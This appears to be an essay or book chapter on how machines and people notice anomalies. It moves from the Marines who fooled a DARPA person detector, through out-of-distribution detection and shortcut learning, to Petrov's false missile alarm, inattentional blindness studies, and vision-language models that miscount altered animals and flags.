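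The addition is the best feature of the design because it changes which details matter. The train delays are irrelevant to a walk to the library, but they matter once the visitor wants to catch a train. The café is also irrelevant at first, but later it marks a closed path. A model with a fixed list of the kinds of things that matter would get one half of the task wrong.

Oka gave the prompt to 12 models, one of them in two versions, and ran each version five times from a fresh start. ChatGPT-4o scored the answers out of 10 on six criteria, such as adaptability and the selection of relevant information, for a maximum of 60. The four commercial models averaged between 41.0 and 53.6, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest. The nine small, openly available models averaged between 0 and 28.0. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the frame problem.

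The gap between the groups is too wide to be an accident of marking, and it suggests that the larger models could sort ten facts by relevance by early 2025. The smaller differences mean less, because one language model marked all the answers, including its own, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. Oka used no human markers, had no human answers for comparison, and reports no significance tests because five runs per model were too few. The prompt also contains no map of the city, so no route can be correct or incorrect, and an answer may get a high mark merely for sounding sensible. ChatGPT-4o was inconsistent across its runs about whether to ignore the flashing windows of a distant building, but it isn't obvious what a person should make of them either.

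For the relevance problem, the more serious limitation is that Oka had already reduced the city to ten numbered facts. Even R2D1 could have checked all ten before the bomb went off. Dennett's robots had no such list and had to pick out the fact that the bomb was on the wagon from everything they knew.

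## The moving cardboard box: how a trained detector misses people

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines approached a robot that was supposed to detect people, and it detected none of them. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted a system to warn a squad in a city when people were approaching. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, according to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines tried to get close enough to touch it undetected.

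Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind a fir tree he had stripped. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Root on the pair under the box: "You could hear them giggling the whole time."

The story is weak evidence because it is an anecdote that one official told one author, with no published data behind it. The retellings explain how five of the eight Marines got through, but not the other three. They also leave out the detector's design, its rate of false alarms, and whether it still detected a Marine who walked up normally that day. Without that comparison, a broken sensor would explain the result as well as the tricks do. Small details vary between versions. In WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), the somersaults cover 300 yards and the training lasts a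 week. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test was no guide to what AI could do by 2023. The story is still a useful illustration because the somersault and the box defeat a detector in two different ways.

### From labelled images to an alarm

Most trained detectors work roughly the same way, and DARPA's probably did too. People draw rectangles around the objects in a large set of images and label each object, for example as "person". The detector, a neural network, scores regions of these images. Training adjusts its weights to raise the scores of regions that contain a labelled object and lower the scores of the rest. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) points out that this trains a detector both to find the objects on its list and to ignore everything else.

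Given a new image, a typical detector produces about 1,000 rectangles, each with a label and a score. It discards those that score below a fixed threshold, removes duplicates and reports what is left. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.5, and a walking Marine scores 0.97, a somersaulting one 0.31 and a bush 0.04. The detector reports only the walking Marine. If the threshold were lowered to 0.3, it would also report the somersaulting one, along with every dog, coat and shadow that scores above 0.3.

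### Missing a person and missing an oddity

A detector that misses a somersaulting Marine has failed to recognise a person in full view. When the Marine is hidden under a cardboard box, a human guard could not recognise a person either, but would probably wonder why the box was crossing the road. The guard knows that boxes don't move by themselves, so if nothing outside is pushing this one, something inside must be. The Marine behind the fir tree is an intermediate case, because parts of him may have been visible and a guard would also know that trees don't move across the ground.

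A detector trained on walking Marines cannot reason like the guard. It only scores how strongly each region of an image resembles the people in its training images. If those images contained any boxes, they counted as background, and training pushed their scores down. A moving box and an empty stretch of road therefore both score low, and neither raises an alarm. By the standard of the detector's training task, the box's low score was correct, because the box did not look like a person.

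A detector that processes one image at a time also has no information about movement. DARPA's system may have had some, since Root said that a walking human looks different from a standing one. Even so, training would have made certain movements another cue for "person" without teaching the system anything about how boxes behave.

The network's internal numbers may still differ between a box and an empty road, even though the output is the same. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use these numbers to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data.

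### Softmax confidence and energy

A classifier can report high confidence in its answer even when the input fits none of its labels. Suppose it has to choose between "person", "dog" and "car". It computes a raw score z for each label, then turns the scores into percentages with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

If a picture of a walking Marine gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which total 58.32. The confidence in "person" is 54.60 / 58.32, or about 94%.

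Suppose a picture of a cardboard box gets scores of −6, −9 and −10. These scores are all low, which suggests that none of the labels fits. But the exponentials are 0.00248, 0.00012 and 0.00005, which total 0.00265, so the confidence in "person" is again about 94%. Each score is 10 lower than before, so each exponential is smaller by the same factor of about 22,000, which cancels in the division. Softmax confidence depends only on how the labels' scores compare with one another, so it can be high even when no label fits well.

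Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the total that softmax divides by. They define the energy of an input as

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logarithm of the total, called the log-sum-exp, is close to the highest raw score when one score is well above the others. A low energy means that at least one label fits well.

| | Raw scores | Confidence in "person" | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
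|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking Marine | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 4.07 | −4.07 |
| Cardboard box | −6, −9, −10 | 94% | −5.93 | 5.93 |

A rule that rejects any input with an energy above 0 would accept the Marine and reject the box. In practice, engineers usually set the cut-off so that the system accepts 95% of familiar images.

Liu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles. It gave 99% confidence to its label for a photograph of a house number, almost the same as for a picture of the kind it was trained on. The log-sum-exp separated the two more clearly, at 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the familiar picture. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the classifier wrongly accepted an average of 51% of images across six unfamiliar sets using softmax confidence, and 33% using energy. When Liu and colleagues also trained it to give high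 energy to a large collection of miscellaneous images, the energy figure fell to about 3%.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that energy will distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so training that depends only on that output does not determine the overall level of the scores. In experiments, unfamiliar images often get lower scores, but one can still score highly if it shares the right features with a familiar image.

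### Unusual inputs and wrong ones

Energy is one method of out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling whether an input belongs to none of the categories a system was trained on. *Towards Open World Detection*, a 2025 survey, describes the usual test for such methods. Researchers train a system on one dataset and then mix in images from others. Some of the added images are "near", showing new categories similar to the old ones, and some are "far", such as pictures of handwritten digits or textures.

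These tests measure how much an image differs from the training data, but an unfamiliar thing need not be an anomaly. A detector trained without any cardboard boxes would flag one lying next to a bin. A detector trained on millions of boxes in a warehouse may instead give a normal score to a box that creeps across the floor by itself, because each individual image of it resembles thousands of others.

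Whether the box's movement is an anomaly also depends on its surroundings. A box sliding across a road is normal in a gale, but the same movement is anomalous on a still day. A score based only on the box's appearance would be the same in both cases.

### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how an object detector handles a familiar object in the wrong place. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions into a photograph of a living room. The detector's training data included both elephants and furniture. In several positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also caused the detector to miss a cup and some books it had previously detected, and to relabel a chair as a couch.

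To find out how common such changes were, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels. They compared the detector's output for the original objects with and without the pasted object. By a fairly loose standard of matching, the output changed substantially at 20.6% of positions. Much of this was because the pasted object hid other things. When it covered none of the objects originally detected, the figure was 4.5%.

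They think the main cause is that a detector mixes information from an object with information from its surroundings. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle around the cat did not correct the label, but also blacking out the background inside the rectangle changed it to "cat". Filling the area outside the rectangle with random noise then changed the label to "dog", although the cat had not changed.

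The experiment is not a clean test of whether detectors understand context. Pasting leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs don't have, and copying an object within its own photograph, where nothing is out of place, also caused errors. In one case, the foot of a copied cow was labelled a remote control when it was near a television. But this mistake suggests that detectors did use context as evidence about what an object is. If so, a detector is less likely to report an elephant in a living room because it is out of place there. A system for noticing anomalies should instead treat that mismatch as a reason to report the elephant.

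### Shortcut learning

Two years later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this sort under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In their simplest example, they trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the objects changed places.

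The same thing happened with a real system that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to training that only requires a system to tell categories apart. The system can use any feature that separates the categories, without having to learn what a typical member looks like or how its features fit together. As a result, if a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin texture, a network may label it "elephant".

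During the Marines' six days of walking, "person" and "upright figure taking steps" would have described almost the same images. A detector could have learned either, and testing it on other images from those six days would not have shown which. It is reasonable to guess that the detector learned something closer to the second, but nothing in the published accounts confirms this.

### Out-of-distribution detection in 2025 and 2026

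By 2026, out-of-distribution detection worked well on images very different from the familiar ones, and badly on similar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a hard test from mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Annotators found 655 photographs that belonged to none of the categories, such as one of a fish called a Denison barb that had been labelled "electric ray". With the cut-off at 95%, a strong classifier using the best available method for each test wrongly accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 65% of the 655 photographs. No practical combination of model and method wrongly accepted less than 51% of the 655.

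This is a severe test, and not all the errors are brittleness as defined earlier, because the people who checked the original labels had also let these photographs through. A further experiment shows more clearly what was missing. Models that compare images with text can score a photograph against both the names of the known categories and a list of names for other things, and reject it if most of the similarity goes to the other names. When a language model supplied 20 close relatives of each known category as the other names, the best model still wrongly accepted 51% of the photographs. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the true names of everything in the 655 photographs, the figure fell to 6%.

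The best model could tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once someone had added "Denison barb" to its list of names. In real use, nobody knows in advance which names to add, a difficulty much like the qualification problem.

Detectors that locate objects have a more basic problem. An out-of-distribution score applies only to rectangles that the detector has reported, so it cannot flag an object that the detector ignored. Montoya and colleagues found that the standard tests did not reveal this problem. In one test, a detector trained on driving scenes reported nothing in 59% of the images, and the published error rates excluded those images. When Montoya and colleagues counted the ignored objects as well, the methods they tested correctly flagged about 14% of unknown objects that resembled the known ones, and between 3% and 9% of the least similar objects. A system trained to detect only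 people is likely to ignore a cardboard box on a traffic circle.

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses a second model to check a detector's labels. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, the method uses SAM 3, a large model that finds whatever a text prompt names, to search for cows. SAM 3 finds no cow there, so the method flags the object as unknown. The method wrongly accepted between 4.6% and 16.5% of unknown objects, compared with 18.9% to 26% for the best earlier method of the same type, and took about a tenth of a second per image. But it too checks only what the detector has reported, and in 37% to 76% of the images with unknown objects, the detector had reported nothing.

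### Detectors without a fixed list

A more promising repair for ignored objects is an open-vocabulary detector, which learns from images paired with text and can search for anything a user describes. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tried several on 179 photographs of roads, each with one marked object, such as a toy, that did not belong there. They compared them with Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a fixed list of categories. Some of the results were:

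| Detector | Prompt | Objects found, out of 179 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | none | 37 | 680 |
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 154 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO | "something on the street" | 100 | 2,400 |
| YOLO-World | "object" | 22 | 0 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 133 | 197 |

Grounding DINO found four times as many objects as Faster R-CNN, a large improvement on the kind of object that fixed-list detectors ignore. It also raised more than ten false alarms per photograph, though some of these may have been real objects that nobody had marked, and the prompt "object" applies to almost anything. Because the prompt is so broad, the result is only a partial answer to the moving box problem. A detector that reports every object on a road will find the box but won't identify it as unusual.

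Performance also depended on things that should not matter. Adding "on the street" to the prompt raised YOLO-World's total from 22 to 133. Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to paste objects at random positions on roads, and found that whether a detector missed an object depended more on the object's position than on its type. Even when the object was always a robot, Grounding DINO repeatedly missed it in certain areas, and these areas differed between scenes.

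*OOVDet* (2026), which proposes a fix, reports that when an object is not on an ordinary open-vocabulary detector's current list of names, the detector often labels it with one of the listed names, with high confidence. Camouflage, as in the fir-tree trick, also remains difficult. *SDDF* (2026) reports that after extra training on camouflaged objects, Grounding DINO scored 34.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, and the largest version of YOLO-World scored 45.7.

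A robot system in *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) separates two tasks that the Marines' detector combined. One network detects anomalies, and another names them without a list of possibilities. The anomaly network is a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. If it is trained on normal scenes, it fills in the hidden parts as a normal scene, so a large difference from the real image indicates something unexpected. This could flag a cardboard box on an empty traffic circle without training on boxes. But a network that examines one image at a time would flag a box that someone had dropped there just as readily as one with two Marines inside.

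### Would wider training data have been enough?

Many engineers would blame the Marines' success on the training data. The detector was trained on six days of one squad doing one thing, so its failure on somersaults is hardly surprising, and a few more days of rolling, crawling and crouching might have fixed it. In a 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre notes that simulated data can help make robotic systems more robust, and gives the example of the self-driving car company Waymo, which had driven 20 billion miles in simulation. The road experiments also support this view, since much of Grounding DINO's advantage over Faster R-CNN comes from the breadth of its training data.

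Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't eliminate shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Grounding DINO's blind areas suggest that they were right, at least about the models of 2025. Scharre adds that in war the enemy looks for whatever the training left out. The Marines found several such gaps in only a day, and an attacker needs just one that the defender hasn't closed.

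The reply still seems right for the somersaults. People move in a limited number of ways, and a detector trained on most of them would probably recognise a new one. The box is different, because more images labelled "person" or "not a person" would not teach a system that boxes stay where they are. Engineers could add images of moving boxes labelled "suspicious", but the next Marines could use a barrel or a laundry cart. Every trick would need its own examples, just as every exception to a frame axiom needed its own clause.

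A stronger version of the reply changes the task as well as the data. A system that learned to predict what happens next in a huge variety of videos might learn that boxes, barrels and carts stay still unless something moves them. It could then flag any of them as anomalous if it started moving across a road, without having seen an example of that particular trick. Training data would then have been enough, because the system would have acquired a world model from it. Later sections describe experiments that test whether video models do learn this.

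A much simpler program that raises an alarm whenever anything moves would probably have caught all eight Marines without any training. It would also have gone off for every dog, passing car and plastic bag, and the squad would soon have switched it off. DARPA wanted a detector that recognised people so that soldiers would not have to deal with those alarms, but the recognition that filtered out dogs and bags also filtered out the box.

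## The false missile alarm and the gorilla in the lung scan: what people notice and miss

A human guard would probably have wondered about the Marines' cardboard box, but nobody tested this by putting a guard on the traffic circle. People sometimes notice a problem that a machine fails to detect. They also miss things that seem impossible to miss, such as a gorilla in a lung scan.

### An attack with five missiles

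Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre near Moscow that received the satellite's data. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" on it, and a reliability rating of "highest". The system then reported four more launches and changed its warning to "missile strike". Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Petrov nevertheless told his superiors that the alarm was false.

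Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected reflected sunlight. The satellite, the main American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line when the siren sounded, so high clouds over the field could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. This light would have been bright, like that of a missile's exhaust, and as more clouds caught the sun, the computer reported more missiles. The mistake resembles the classifier's high confidence that a cardboard box was a person.

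Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also reasoned that the Americans had no missile defence and would lose at least half their population when the Soviet Union struck back. He told Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, that he considered them "a militant nation, but not a suicidal one". Both reasons drew on knowledge of what a nuclear attack is for, and therefore of how one would look. He also knew what a single launch looked like, because he had watched many American rockets on the centre's monitors. Each had appeared as a bright, lengthening trail, and this time there was no trail.

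He also doubted the warning system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. A reported launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he found it suspicious that this one had passed them all. Before the alarm, he had noticed that the line between day and night ran across the United States just as the satellite came into position, which might have caused errors in its calculations.

The computer's program gave a stronger warning for five launches than for one, but Petrov thought five was far too few for a real attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a real attack would begin with as few as five missiles one time in 100, and that a faulty system would report as few as five half the time. A fault would then be 50 times as likely as an attack to produce such a report. An officer who was 98% sure of an attack before considering the number would drop to about 50-50, which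 is where Petrov put the odds thirty years later.

Some of the evidence that reassured Petrov was weak. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, which the broadcaster RFE/RL lists among his reasons. But as Forden and colleagues explain, Soviet ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, which is why the satellites were there. Petrov had eight to ten minutes from the first alarm to decide, and in that time the radars would probably have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real.

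Luck also played a part. Petrov was standing in for a friend that night, and he believed his colleagues, professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have reported the attack as real.

Popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, but Podvig doubts it. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, officers at several higher levels would have assessed it, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) still credits him with courage, because the satellites' designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers.

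The story is limited evidence about human judgement because there is no matching case in which the attack was real. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have had a perfect record. Petrov's reasons suggest that he did better than that, but he gave them years afterwards. Podvig describes a less famous case from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others all recognised the order as a mistake, so Petrov may have been less exceptional than he thought.

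### The hydrant on the mailbox

Psychologists have studied how people notice oddity with much simpler material. In the experiments of Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, people saw pictures of scenes for 150 milliseconds, about as long as a single glance. In some pictures, one object broke one or more of five rules:

| Rule | How a fire hydrant could break it |
|---|---|
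| Objects rest on something | It floats in the air |
| Objects hide what is behind them | The building behind shows through it |
| Objects belong in certain kinds of scene | It stands in a kitchen |
| Objects have usual places within a scene | It sits on top of a mailbox in a street |
| Objects have familiar sizes | It is larger than a building |

When Biederman and colleagues asked whether an object broke a rule, people could often tell at a glance, and they did better the more rules it broke. The most telling case is the hydrant on the mailbox. Streets contain both, so a system that had learned only which objects occur together could flag the hydrant in the kitchen but not this one. People detected objects in the wrong place at least as well as objects in the wrong kind of scene, so they must have taken in how the objects were arranged.

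In another experiment, people had to say whether a named object was present at a marked spot. They were slower and less accurate when the object broke a rule, except when the background showed through it. Normal objects in the same picture were as easy to detect as usual, which suggests that people had understood the scene correctly and that their expectations made the odd object harder to detect. The object detectors that missed an elephant in a living room had a similar weakness, but people, unlike those detectors, could also report the oddity when asked.

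Later researchers call this kind of knowledge scene grammar. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, large fixed objects act as anchors that predict where smaller ones will be. Someone looking for shampoo in a bathroom can ignore the toilet and the sink and search around the shower. *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects* (Draschkow and Võ, 2017) describes two ways of breaking the grammar. A football in a fridge is the wrong object for the scene, while a bar of soap hovering above a sink is the right object in an impossible place. According to *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception*, Võ and Wolfe found that wrong objects produced a negative electrical response in the brain, usually 300 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and misplaced objects produced a later positive one.

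An odd object holds people's gaze once they look at it. Researchers disagree about whether it also attracts the eye from the edge of vision. If it doesn't, people may notice an anomaly only when they happen to be looking in the right direction.

### Surprise as prediction error

In the 1860s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain interprets what the eyes deliver by making unconscious guesses based on past experience. A modern descendant of this idea is the prediction-error account. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and works mainly on the difference between the prediction and what arrives. In its simplest form:

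new estimate = prediction + w × (input − prediction)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much an error changes the estimate. If the brain predicts a brightness of 20 for a patch of a scene and receives 80, the error is 60. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 50, and with a weight of 0.02, it rises only to 21.2. On this account, people notice an anomaly when a large error also has a large weight.

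The account would explain why Dennett's snack-maker is startled by concrete mayonnaise without ever having considered the possibility. The brain predicts soft mayonnaise and needs to do nothing more unless the prediction fails. People would therefore not have to inspect every irrelevant fact, as R2D1 does. The account also fits the finding, discussed in a later section, that infants look longer at impossible events. Its main difficulty is that people can look straight at something highly unpredictable and not notice it.

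### Gorillas in videos and lungs

Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count how many times a team in white shirts passed a ball in a video. Someone in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half the viewers didn't notice. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) defines as missing something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task.

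Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts doing familiar work would notice something unexpected. They had 24 radiologists search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. In the final set they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Twenty-five people without medical training found fewer nodules in the same search, and all of them missed the gorilla.

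All four people who saw the gorilla were radiologists. If training made no difference, chance alone would produce that split about one time in 20, so the experiment doesn't settle whether expertise helps. Hults and colleagues review several later studies, some with more useful objects than a gorilla:

| Viewers | Task | Unexpected object | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 radiologists | Find lung nodules | Gorilla | 83% |
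| 25 untrained people | Find lung nodules | Gorilla | 100% |
| 699 anaesthetists and trainees | Assess patients before surgery | Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 95% |
| 50 radiologists | Find lung nodules | Large breast mass | 66% |
| 50 radiologists | Find lung nodules | Swollen lymph nodes | 30% |
| Police trainees | Simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 58% |
| Experienced police officers | Simulated traffic stop | Gun on the dashboard | 33% |

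The same 50 radiologists looked for nodules in one scan that contained both the breast mass and the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that noticing one problem might have prompted some radiologists to look for another. Missing a mass is a more worrying error than missing a gorilla, but the researchers also point out that it may not be inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because radiologists know they should report anything abnormal.

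What people look for affects what they miss. In experiments with moving shapes, viewers who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey shape than a light grey one. Viewers who tracked the white shapes showed the opposite pattern. Attention seems to filter objects by how closely they resemble the target, much as the Marines' detector did.

A defender of the prediction-error account can reply that concentrating on nodules lowers the weight of every other error, including the one the gorilla produces. That is possible, but the brain then has to set the weights before it knows what the errors are. A low weight that is appropriate for a harmless shadow would be disastrous if the error came from a tumour, so the formula doesn't solve the relevance problem.

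### Partial models in people

These failures support the sceptical view that people, like machines, rely on rules of thumb and partial models, and only seem to have a general understanding of situations because most situations are familiar.

The best evidence is that experts miss unexpected objects in their own work. Among the 699 anaesthetists and trainees, those with more than 15 years of experience missed the gorilla about as often as those with five years or fewer. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 samples of people, in which standard measures of intelligence and attention poorly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. Some medical errors also resemble those of a statistical recogniser. A patient diagnosed with tuberculosis died of a lymphoma that doctors had missed, possibly because the cancerous cells in a biopsy looked like tuberculosis.

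Even Petrov's success fits this view. He relied on a rule of thumb, "Nobody starts a war with five missiles," and didn't understand the satellite well enough to know what had gone wrong. If the Americans had planned a small first strike to disable Soviet communications, the same rule would have misled him.

The usual reply is that human errors come from limited attention and disappear once people look properly. A radiologist who is shown the gorilla needs no training to know that it should not be there. In one study that Hults and colleagues cite, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The radiologists already had the knowledge they needed, whereas no instruction would have enabled the Marines' detector to flag the box as suspicious.

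The reply is convincing about the gorilla but generalises too far. The two radiologists had been told what to look for, and trained recognisers also improve greatly with that kind of help, as the models in the Denison barb test did. Having no other task helps less. Of 34 surgeons and trainees who watched a video of an operation without any task, 18 missed a surgical swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 36 of 39 who were counting instrument movements. The doctors who mistook lymphoma for tuberculosis may have been looking carefully at the right cells.

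So people's knowledge is incomplete, and they often fail to use what they have. Their advantage over the Marines' detector is that, when asked a question such as "is anything odd here?", they can use knowledge that their current task did not call for. Newer systems should be tested for the same ability.

### What a fair comparison requires

The gorilla experiments show how easily a test could unfairly favour people or machines. DARPA's detector had to find people, while the imagined guard had to notice anything suspicious. To compare them on the same task, a tester could ask human guards to press a button whenever they saw a person, then count how many mentioned the box. Some guards would probably not mention it. Alternatively, the tester could ask both the guards and the machine to report anything unusual, which requires a machine that can take such an instruction.

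The instructions given to people and models must create the same expectations as well as use the same wording. Hults and colleagues stress that an experiment can surprise each person only once, because anyone who has seen one gorilla will look for another. In a test of 500 pictures with something wrong in each, people will soon start looking for the errors, while a model that starts each question afresh will have no memory of the earlier pictures. A tester can correct this by warning the model that something may be wrong, or by showing each person only one odd picture, which requires many people.

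Researchers also have to measure human performance, since few people would have guessed that 83% of radiologists would miss the gorilla. Some of the language tests discussed later include human scores. Without them, people may compare a machine with an ideal observer who never misses anything. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One photograph showed a child running towards the road, and 10% of participants did not report seeing the child. When the person in the photograph was standing near the road instead of running, more than half of participants missed that person.

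## The five-legged dog: when expectation overrides the image

The radiologists who missed the gorilla were looking for something else. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can miss an anomaly even when asked about it directly. Many of these models answer "four" when shown a picture of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has.

The Marines' detector had a fixed set of labels and no information about how boxes behave. Vision-language models have learned a lot about dogs, and that knowledge seems to cause the mistake.

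### Ninety-one animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. For the animals, they had a language model list 100 well-known species, then had an image generator draw each one from the side and add a leg. People checked the pictures and kept one per species where the legs were clear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The image generators also had trouble with unusual requests, and one often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five on its badge.

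Earlier tests of this kind had often put a false claim into the question, so the wording itself might have caused the errors. Vo and colleagues asked "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", neither of which suggests an answer. They also checked that the models could handle the ordinary versions. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the test itself, which the researchers called VLMBias, the same models averaged 17.05%:

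| Subject | What changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Logos | Stripes, rings or other marks | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

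The illusions had yes-or-no answers, so 51% is about what a coin would score. The other six subjects averaged only 11%.

About three quarters of the answers (75.7%) were the wrong answers the researchers had predicted, such as four legs for a dog. Ordinary miscounting would also have produced threes and sixes.

The grids show that an expectation doesn't have to come from training. Vo and colleagues drew them from scratch, so no model could have been trained on them, yet 43% of the answers gave the number of marks that the surrounding cells implied.

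The models also answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were right about all the original pictures but only 25% of the altered ones, which is worse than guessing. Their general tendency to say yes may explain part of this result.

### Removing the background and reasoning for longer

Vo and colleagues then cut the objects out of their surroundings and asked the counting questions again. Average accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38%, and the share of stock wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. The number of legs had not changed, so the surroundings must have been encouraging the stock answer. The 41-point fall in stock answers was about twice the gain in accuracy, so roughly half of the stock answers that disappeared were replaced by other mistakes.

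Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, peaked at about 40%, and then fell. This correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the fall, since difficult pictures may produce longer reasoning. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging the image, its accuracy kept rising with the time it spent using them. But it used the tools on only 30% of the questions, so its overall score rose only from 23% to 25%.

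Most later studies find a modest benefit from reasoning, but in one test from October 2026, asking a small model to reason step by step made it answer more often from expectation than it otherwise did.

### Scores in 2026

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that avoids some weaknesses of the first. It uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The 16 models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and 14 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but dropped to 47.5% on the altered ones. In over three quarters of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count.

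People scored 98.9% and 97.5% on the same pictures. Those figures slightly overstate individual accuracy, because each answer is the majority answer of 25 people. People working under a time limit on VLMBias scored between about 45% and 96%. The models in the newer test were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers switched off their reasoning for the main results.

Missing parts were harder than extra ones. When an animal was missing a leg, the models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when something had been added.

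*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 pairs. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Doubao Seed 1.8, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5. Their scores varied widely. On multiple-choice questions about altered counts, GPT-5.4 scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on the ordinary versions, so expectation barely affected its accuracy on the altered pictures.

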